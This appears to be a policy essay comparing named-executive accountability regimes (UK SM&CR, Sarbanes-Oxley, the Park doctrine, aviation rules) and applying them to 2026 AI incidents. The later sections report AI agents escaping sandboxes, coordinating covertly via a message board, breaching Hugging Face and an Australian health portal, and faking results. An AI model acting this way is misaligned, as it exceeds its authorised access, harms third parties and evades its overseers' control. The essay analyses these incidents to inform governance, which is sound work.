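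Two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready. SABIS based its letter on confirmations from its own suppliers. Some of these confirmations had caveats or described work the suppliers expected to finish. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He told TSB's board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter, which the board never saw. He also did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches went wrong.

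The PRA fined him £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. He fell short on one fairly narrow matter, accepting a supplier's assurance without investigating it enough. A careful officer in his place could have asked for the test results, questioned the caveats and shown the board the letter. The PRA did not find that he had caused every fault in the new system, and it acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the original date in November 2017.

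The case is good evidence that a written list of responsibilities makes it easier to hold someone to account. It is less impressive as a deterrent. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure and was less than half a per cent of the £18.9 million that TSB paid the PRA. He had previously run SABIS's Spanish company, so he probably knew the supplier better than anyone else at TSB, but he still didn't question its letter.

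### How many senior managers have regulators pursued?

The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020. Most of the cases it had finished by then concerned breaches of the older rules, because investigations take years. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers on 27 April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the senior managers certification regime*. Adding the two figures would be misleading, because both regulators can investigate the same person and the PRA's total includes closed cases.

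Published penalties are far fewer. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to discover who had written a whistleblowing letter. The FCA later decided to ban him and fine him again over a letter that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and reduced that fine to about £1.1 million.

Staley was penalised for things he personally did or approved, which a regulator could probably have punished without a statement of responsibilities. Abarca's case comes closer to what the commission wanted, because it concerned how he managed his area. But the law firm Macfarlanes noted that even in this case the PRA made findings about Abarca's own assurance to the board. The firm was still waiting to see whether senior managers could be liable for their subordinates' misconduct.

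Banks must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 16 such notices about senior managers, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA called the number of notices "modest". The count alone doesn't show whether senior managers behaved very well or banks were reluctant to discipline them formally and tell the regulator.

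### Did bankers behave differently?

In the PRA's survey for its 2020 evaluation, 94 per cent of the senior managers and 96 per cent of the firms that responded thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. In a separate survey, about 70 per cent of the PRA's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

Those percentages are less persuasive than they look, because the respondents knew who was asking and a bank has an obvious reason to give its regulator a favourable answer. The PRA itself advised caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the 120 firms surveyed were under 10 per cent of those covered. That objection is weaker, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 quite well, and a larger sample would not remove the incentive to please the regulator.

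UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, Mondaq reported. It found less evidence of change among other staff. A trade association has an interest in the result, although the finding fits the regime, which puts most of its pressure on senior managers.

The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Employees' accounts of their leaders are more reliable than leaders' accounts of themselves. However, the 2019 survey covered a wider group of staff, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Over roughly the same period, banks were adapting to new rules on capital and bonuses and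 to the separation of retail from investment banking.

Pay data should be harder for firms to present favourably. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events after which they cut someone's variable pay. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had any additional effect, because separate rules on bonuses had come in earlier.

For *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (2024), Hickman and Brener interviewed senior industry insiders independently of the regulators. Several described more conscientious decisions and clearer records of who decided what. Others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. Both can easily happen at the same bank, and either could produce a longer paper trail. Interviewees also disagreed about whether the small number of penalties meant the regime had failed.

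Hickman and Brener found little support for critics' prediction that good candidates would refuse senior jobs or demand "danger money", though some interviewees thought the regime put off non-executive directors. Several firms later told the government that the regime deterred candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. Both accounts may be right, since someone who has always worked under the regime may mind it less than someone who could take a similar job in New York.

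Interviews can show how people explain their behaviour but can't measure how often a bank mistreats customers. A better test might use the staggered start dates, comparing complaints or losses before and after insurers joined in full in December 2018 and most other financial firms joined a year later. Even this would leave considerable doubt, because insurance and banking differ in so many ways.

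### Who answers for a bank's AI?

UK regulators apply the existing regime to banks' use of AI and have not created a separate senior post for it. The FCA's *AI Update* of April 2024 pointed to two roles at larger firms. The chief operations function is responsible for technology systems, and the chief risk function for the overall management of risk controls. A senior manager who runs a business line that uses AI also answers for that business.

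Suppose a bank buys a model to decide whether to grant loans, and the model wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. The head of lending would have to explain why the bank used it, the chief operations officer how the bank tested and maintained it, and the chief risk officer why the controls missed the errors. To hold any of them liable, the regulator would have to prove that that person failed to take reasonable steps; the model's mistakes alone would not be enough. After the TSB case, a manager who had relied on the supplier's letter about the model would have a weak defence.

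The PRA's 2023 policy on model risk, which covers AI models, applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It requires each bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. The PRA had earlier issued guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for algorithmic trading, but by 2020 it wanted to limit the growth of such guidance and use existing roles where it could.

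Existing roles leave room for dispute over who is accountable when several people control parts of one system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to clarify who should be accountable for harm that a firm causes through AI. No published penalty has yet tested what counts as reasonable steps for an AI model, so managers have to infer the standard from cases such as Abarca's.

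### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The UK government and regulators now want to halve the regime's administrative burden. After consulting from July to October 2025, the government concluded in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) that several statutory requirements added paperwork without improving conduct. Many of the 58 responses came from firms or trade associations that bear the costs. Most of the first, smaller changes took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

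On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed a second round of reforms. The largest change would abolish the Certification Regime, under which firms check every year that staff below the top level are fit for their jobs. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) cites the FCA's estimate that firms' compliance costs, now £434.5 million a year, would fall by about 53 per cent. Ending certification would account for £133 million of the saving.

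For named officials, the change to approval matters more. Firms could fill certain posts, including head of internal audit and chair of the risk committee, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The posts would carry the same duties and liability. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that unsuitable candidates might get through. The PRA has never formally refused anyone, so it is hard to judge how many unsuitable candidates it was keeping out.

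Firms would also stop sending revised statements of responsibilities to the regulators, but would have to keep current versions internally. This is a reasonable way to reduce paperwork if firms keep those versions honestly. After a disaster, however, a statement the regulator received beforehand is better evidence than one retrieved from the bank's own files.

The proposals would also remove "other overall responsibility", Abarca's category of senior manager. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that regulators think firms have overused it as a catch-all, and says the removal would apply only to firms regulated by the FCA alone. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) says the category is common at banks and other firms regulated by both the FCA and the PRA, and expects its holders' responsibilities to pass to other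 senior managers. On that account, a bank in TSB's position would have to give the technology chief's responsibilities to someone in another approved post, who might know less about technology but would probably have more power.

Much of this depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026). National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that the regulators are consulting until 22 January 2027 and plan final rules for the second half of that year. The duty to take reasonable steps would survive, and the cuts fall mainly on the paperwork around it, so the changes don't mean that personal accountability failed.

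### Executives who certify the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Since 2002, two overlapping sections of the act have required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to certify its periodic reports.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the officers certify | They have read the report, know of no material falsehood in it and believe that the accounts are fair. They have also evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers | The report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances |
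| Who enforces it | The SEC, through civil cases | Federal prosecutors |
| Maximum criminal penalty | None in the section itself | $1 million and 10 years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report, or $5 million and 20 years for doing so wilfully |

Section 302 has probably affected more people than the two executives who sign. A chief executive can't inspect every ledger, so many companies ask divisional managers to sign internal certifications first. A factory manager, for example, may have to confirm in writing that the factory's inventory figures are right. These certifications give the chief executive some assurance, and someone to blame if the figures are wrong.

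The first chief executive tried under the certification provision was acquitted. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, over an accounting fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and two of them, William Owens and Weston Smith, admitted certifying false reports. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him. In June 2005 an Alabama jury cleared him on all 36 counts.

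Scrushy's signature proved that he had certified the accounts, but not that he knew they were false. Because of Congress, chief executives could no longer claim that nobody had asked them to check, but prosecutors still had the harder task of proving knowledge. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, which requires less proof, ordered Scrushy to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

Prosecutors have since used section 906 sparingly. When they can prove that an executive knew about a fraud, they can usually charge securities or wire fraud anyway, so the small number of certification cases doesn't mean that fraudsters go free. Section 304 gives the SEC an easier way to recover executives' pay. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and finance chief may have to return bonuses and profits from selling company shares for the year after the faulty accounts were first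 published. The former chief executive of CSK Auto, a car parts retailer, agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of wrongdoing.

### What the accounting studies found

A month before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by 14 August 2002. The order gave economists an unusually clear event to study. If a signature gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when it arrived.

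Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the market barely reacted when executives certified their companies' earnings. Investors seemed to have already worked out which companies were in trouble. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose unusually after certification, especially at banks whose finances were harder for outsiders to understand. The two results are compatible if certification matters more to investors when they know less about a company's finances. With only 42 banks in Hirtle's sample, other news that month could have influenced her result. Neither study measured whether executives became more honest.

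Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined more than 8,000 American companies between 1987 and 2005 and distinguished two ways to raise reported profits. A company can change its estimates, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or change the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts just before the quarter ends. Companies increasingly used the first method until 2002, then used it much less and the second more.

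That pattern is worrying for anyone who hopes that a signature will change conduct. Executives certify that the accounts are fair, and accounts can be fair even if the company made an unwise cut to its research budget, so some managers may have switched to a method that the certificate didn't cover. But the study compared periods before and after 2002, when much else changed. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had collapsed, Congress had created a new regulator for auditors, and investors were paying more attention to fraud.

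Peter Iliev's 2010 study isolated the effect of one part of the Act, section 404, which requires companies to report on their internal controls. The government at first exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, so Iliev compared companies just above and just below that cutoff. Those that had to comply reported more cautious earnings and lost market value because of the cost. The same method can't isolate the effect of certification, because that requirement applied to companies of all sizes.

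John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2014. They concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but that the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. The evidence is weaker still for the certification requirement, which is only one part of the Act. The studies do cast doubt on the extreme claim that requiring a signature immediately transformed what investors believed about large companies.

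### Guilty without knowing

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors don't have to prove knowledge, which they failed to do in the case against Scrushy. The doctrine began with the case of Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a Buffalo company that bought medicines, relabelled them and sold them on. Some were mislabelled or too weak. The jury convicted him but not his company, and in 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that someone in charge could guard against such mistakes, whereas patients could not.

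*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger organisation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about Baltimore. He asked his staff, who told him that the manager responsible was dealing with it. When inspectors returned in 1972, they still found signs of rodents.

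The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction, for which he had been fined $250. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park had delegated the job, but after the trouble in Philadelphia he should have known that his system wasn't working.

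The penalty has since become more serious. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened about 56,000 people. Its owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter, who ran operations, pleaded guilty as responsible officers. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that prison was unconstitutional for someone who hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected their argument two to one. The company's own tests had found salmonella in its barns for years, and one judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent.

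Park and the DeCosters had both received warnings. Under the doctrine, a court could in principle convict a careful executive who had power over a violation but no sign of it, though prosecutors tend to pick cases with a history of warnings or serious harm. In 2011 the FDA added criteria for such cases to its staff manual. Staff are to consider how serious the violation was, whether it was part of a pattern and whether the officer could have corrected it. They can also consider whether the officer knew about it, although the law doesn't require knowledge.

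A first offence under the food and drug law is usually a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding and received probation. The government also barred them from federal health programmes, which can end a career in medicine. Four executives of Synthes, a company that tested a bone cement on patients without authorisation, went to prison in 2011 for five to nine months. Such cases are rare, which is partly why these two are famous.

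Nobody has a good estimate of how much safer the doctrine has made food or drugs. It has covered the whole American industry since 1943, leaving no comparable group of companies without it. After the egg outbreak, a new federal rule on egg safety and a broad food safety law also took effect. Any later fall in salmonella could be due to those rules, to testing, or to egg producers who had read about the DeCosters. The low number of prosecutions is equally compatible with a strong deterrent and with one that most executives have never heard of.

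### Control of money and staff in aviation

A court could convict Park only if he had enough power to prevent the violation. American aviation law applies the same idea before anything goes wrong. Under Part 5 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulations, an airline must designate an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff those operations need. The executive also keeps ultimate responsibility for safety, whatever other jobs they have.

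Under this rule, an airline's accountable executive must control the budget, so a safety manager who has to ask someone else for money doesn't qualify. If engineers want to take ten aircraft out of service for repairs, the executive must be able to pay for the work and accept the cancelled flights. A laboratory's Responsible Official, by contrast, may only be able to influence the budget. Airlines still have safety specialists, but they work for the accountable executive, who must appoint managers to run the safety system day to day.

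The FAA adopted the rule for airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to charter operators and some manufacturers. The rule is part of a safety management system, which also requires airlines to look for hazards, assess risks and let employees report problems confidentially. Fatal airline accidents in the United States were already so rare that a small change in their number would be weak evidence of whether any single requirement worked. The case for giving the named person control of money and staff therefore rests mostly on common sense.

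## What would a laboratory-style official have had to do in the AI incidents of 2026?

An official with the duties of an American Responsible Official (RO) would have had to tell the government in late May 2026 that OpenAI's agents had escaped their containment, more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The same official would have had to report a breach of an Australian health portal by mid-August, about four weeks before OpenAI did. Whether such an official would have prevented the Hugging Face attack is much less clear. No law required any developer to have such an official, so every claim about what one would have changed is a judgement.

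### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws in software. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards its public products have and relied on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to keep the agents off the internet. Agents got out through flaws in a piece of shared software, found other people's login details online and used them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

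Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone used the shared software as a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how ExploitGym marked their answers.

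The table follows OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised by Dubach, gives the same dates for when the agents entered its production systems (11 July) and lost access (13 July).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team saw some of this activity and some of the messages |
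| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigated an outage in the shared software | They found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | The security team had removed exposed login details and blocked the flaw it knew about |
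| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI reported no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reported no alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs |
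| 20 and 21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face on the first day and the public on the second |

The warnings reached different people. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI wrote that its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the incident eight days later. An infection at Texas A&M went unreported in 2006 for a similar reason, because the head of the laboratory told one official, who did not pass the news on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

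OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a shorter account published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". An executive whose liability depended on having taken reasonable steps would much prefer "could have", because "should have" suggests that a reasonable step was missed.

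OpenAI described the tests as routine. Its report doesn't name whoever authorised them or whoever allowed them to restart on 7 July, although only a few staff used the research model.

It is also unclear who could have stopped the runs. In June the on-call staff "advised" that the run needn't stop, which leaves open who made the decision. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing and restarting activity, so those rights presumably weren't clear before. The alert on 19 July came just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research system. All three alerts fell on a weekend, which is a good reason for the laboratory rule that a responsible official or an alternate must be available outside working hours.

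This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood's researchers spent six days at the company, but its response to the incident was outside their scope, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They said that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that, while drafting the report, they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. Laboratory inspectors have less reason to worry about this because they don't need an invitation.

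A registered laboratory must immediately report a release beyond its primary containment barriers, even if nobody falls ill. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI occurred on 26 May. A responsible official would have had to notify the government then, and a regulator could have asked before 7 July what had changed. But no such regulator existed for AI, and even if one had, OpenAI's answer might have satisfied it.

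### Would a named person have stopped the tests?

A contact person at OpenAI would probably have made no difference. Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, so it had no reason to call OpenAI. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement instead, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

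A compliance officer would have had the best chance of intervening. If OpenAI had made its staff report every containment failure to one person, that person would have known about the failures in May, June and early July together and could have kept the tests from restarting. There was a reasonable case for restarting, though, because the security team had fixed the problem it knew about. The agents then escaped through a different, undiscovered flaw. An officer who saw only the security fix might well have approved the restart, but one who also knew that agents with separate tasks were messaging each other might have asked why, a question the fix didn't address. To act on the answer, the officer would have needed the power to delay research.

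A certifying executive would have made a difference only if they had to sign before each restart. The whole episode, which lasted ten weeks from the first message to public disclosure, could have fallen between two annual statements like those in California's SB 1047. Even on 7 July, an executive could have certified the sandbox in good faith, because OpenAI had tested it. Carlos Abarca of TSB also relied on other people's assurances, and his regulator fined him for not questioning them enough.

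A personally liable executive would have had most to fear from the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, when the company already had evidence that its containment had failed. Before May, the executive could have argued fairly convincingly that nobody had foreseen such an attack. OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Fear of a penalty might have kept the tests closed for longer, but that would have helped only if someone had used the time to find the unknown flaw or improve the monitoring.

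Better monitoring might have done more than naming a responsible official. OpenAI has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with this incident in mind. A compliance officer with real authority could have refused to allow the tests without monitoring, which seems the most plausible way a named person could have prevented the attack.

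### Four weeks to report a breach

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance system. It obtained non-public data, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents the government released in November. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The breach therefore seems to have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia.

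A responsible official must report "upon discovery", so the duty would not have applied during the first 54 days. It would have begun on 12 August at the latest. The official would then have had to notify the regulator immediately and submit a written report within a week.

OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar explanation to an Australian parliamentary inquiry but conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information". The RO's two-stage reporting already provides for a first report based on partial information.

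OpenAI also sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only after nine days. A laboratory's RO has an established regulator to call, but OpenAI had to choose a recipient, so a law that named an official at the company would also need to name one in the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but said the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

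A compliance officer with a personal duty to report would probably have brought the notice forward to mid-August, and Services Australia could have dealt with the flaw about a month sooner. A contact person couldn't have made the notice come earlier, because the agency hadn't detected anything to ask about. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have found the breach without the email. A contact might have saved some time afterwards, since Australia's signals intelligence agency had to go through OpenAI's local team and then help arrange a call with San Francisco, set for five days later.

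Having an executive certify statements would have changed the reporting date only if a statement was due in August. Personal liability would have been unusually easy to enforce because a regulator could have proved the delay with two dates, whereas in the Hugging Face case it would have had to show that a technical decision was unreasonable. But a strict deadline might encourage staff to delay recording that they had "discovered" anything.

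OpenAI later reported hacks faster without a named official. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, helped by real-time monitoring, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is encouraging, but Albanese had already criticised the company in public, so it is weak evidence of how quickly a developer would report a breach nobody was asking about.

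In an earlier and less encouraging incident, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Laboratory employees in that position could use the inspectors general's hotline. OpenAI also submitted an incident report to EU regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026).

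A named official might also have settled who had to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about Hugging Face because the investigation was continuing. Sam Altman declined to appear before the Australian inquiry on 6 October and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian law could designate a particular person, but it might also need a residence rule like Canada's for biological safety officers (BSOs), since Kwon had to fly in from the United States.

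### Breaches at Anthropic

Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Officer, so having the post wasn't enough to prevent the breaches, though that officer may have had no say in how staff configured a test. An RO's annual inspection could also miss such a test if staff set it up the week after. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents at major developers defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

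### Where the comparison with a laboratory breaks down

Some of an RO's duties assume things about a workplace that aren't true of an AI developer. The last column of the table is a judgement about what legislation could achieve.

| | Pathogen laboratory | AI developer | Could a law remove the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Staff record stored samples | Staff can copy a model almost instantly | Partly, by requiring a register of copies |
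| Place | Work happens in registered rooms | Agents run on many computers and can reach others | Partly, by licensing test environments |
| Stage | The rules apply during research | Some duties begin only at release | Yes, by covering internal use |
| Who does the work | Vetted people | Thousands of agents at once | No |
| Outside firms | The entity controls its registered space | Tests may depend on suppliers' software | Partly, through contracts and inspection |
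| Safety standard | Staff follow established biosafety guidance | The company largely writes its own | Yes, though technical standards would take time |

OpenAI's attempt to shut down its research model illustrates the inventory problem. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was closed, but six days later they found another version and shut it down too. A law could require a register of every copy of a dangerous model and its location, but someone would still have to check the register against what was running.

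A law could also define a developer's equivalent of a registered room, such as a sandbox for hacking tests. The official, or a deputy, would need live access to the monitoring system and the ability to stop a test remotely, because being beside the servers would achieve little.

The simplest difference to remove is when the duties begin. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only, so a rule requiring an executive's signature before public release would not have covered it. Legislators could require the official's approval before any test that disables safeguards, much as a laboratory needs approval for certain restricted experiments.

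Outside firms are harder to cover. OpenAI's agents escaped through package software developed by JFrog, a software company. They also launched part of the attack using another organisation's program running on Modal, a cloud computing service. A law could make OpenAI's official responsible for checking suppliers' software before a test, but it couldn't realistically give that official control over every service an escaped agent might reach. Responsibility was difficult to assign even at Pirbright, where the two laboratories shared only a drain.

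Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to "come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". An RO, by contrast, already has a reporting rule to follow when an accident happens. California requires reports of critical safety incidents, but its categories mostly concern death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that only reaches the internet may not count. Legislators could fairly quickly define containment failures and set a deadline and a recipient for reports of them. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. A detailed standard for building sandboxes would take longer, and agents might find new ways around it before regulators finished writing it.

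The number of agents may be the hardest difference to overcome. METR's report describes OpenAI launching tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone. OpenAI was later using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search roughly 50 petabytes of records for incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations. METR's researchers had only about 1,300 transcripts, but each was so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable. A named official couldn't supervise this work as an RO can supervise a laboratory, by walking round it and reading its training records. A law could require developers to keep the records and run monitors, but the official would have to rely on software to find most problems.

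The agents' speed makes personal supervision even less realistic. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several others. An official who had to approve every emergency stop might not be able to read the evidence in time. OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, and it is working towards automatic shutdowns. The official would therefore have to let staff and software stop a test without asking, and personally decide whether to restart it.

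## Would a named AI executive reduce risk or only take the blame?

A named executive would probably reduce some risks if the law gave that person the power to stop work and a duty to report problems quickly. If the law added only a penalty, the executive would mostly take the blame. Legal scholars disagree about how much personal liability improves a company's conduct, and nobody has tested its effect on AI developers.

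### What a named person could change

An executive who is personally responsible has a reason to find out what is happening. *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* (Noon, 2026) describes organisations that have an AI policy but where nobody could say, without checking, who is accountable if a particular system harms someone. Noon advises British boards on governance, so he has a professional interest in the problem, and most of the organisations he has in mind presumably use AI rather than build it. But OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer of 2026, when warnings about its agents reached different teams.

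Safety concerns would also be more likely to reach the chief executive. An engineer who thinks a sandbox is leaking may have to persuade her manager, who then has to persuade someone else. If the chief executive must answer for what the company knew about leaks, each manager has a reason to pass the warning on. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A duty to know would remove the legal advantage of avoiding such knowledge, though the knowledge would still be uncomfortable.

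Naming an executive would give regulators a specific person to question. In August 2026, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, as Slabe noted in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). A company can answer a demand for records with thousands of documents without providing anyone who has read them all. It can also choose its witness, as OpenAI did when it sent its chief strategy officer to the Australian inquiry. A named executive couldn't easily say that another department was responsible.

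Shareholders pay a company's fine, and the company may reimburse an executive's fine, but an executive sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally. Senator Murphy relied on this difference when he promised that his bill would threaten the heads of AI companies with prison.

Prosecutors may also learn more if they can charge both the company and its executives. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) quotes the law professor John Coffee, who would pursue both "in the hope that each can be induced to turn on the other". The company might hand over an executive's emails in return for a lighter penalty, or the executive might testify that the board told her to hurry. Braithwaite adds that a threat to the company may be the only thing that moves a board to dismiss a powerful chief executive.

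### The vice-president responsible for going to jail

In 1984 Braithwaite reported that two American drug company executives had the job title "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Joel Lexchin, a Canadian health policy researcher, explains that they would serve any prison sentence if a court convicted their companies. Two interviews don't show how common the practice was, but an AI developer could easily copy it by giving the accountable executive's post to a well-paid official with little influence. The people who set the release dates would then be safer from punishment than before.

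A company can also steer blame towards an employee after something goes wrong. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Laurent Cohen-Tanugi on Scapegoating in Corporate Crime Cases*, Cohen-Tanugi, a lawyer, says that when an employee asks for independent advice, some employers provide one of the company's own law firms, on a restricted budget and without disclosing the conflict of interest.

Cohen-Tanugi still wants prosecutors to pursue individuals, but to "target the right people". A statute can help by specifying the post. It could name the chief executive, or require the named person to control money and staff, as American aviation law does. It could also include the defence from the *Park* case for an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation. A safety officer whose company gave her no power would then have a defence, and a prosecutor would have to look at more senior people.

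Braithwaite, following the Australian lawyer Brent Fisse, thinks that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it, including the company, its board, its executives and outside firms that helped. Most would do so by, for example, repairing the harm or losing a post, rather than through criminal punishment. On that view, a named executive is one of several people to question, and the law should not let the others off.

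### When nobody in particular decided

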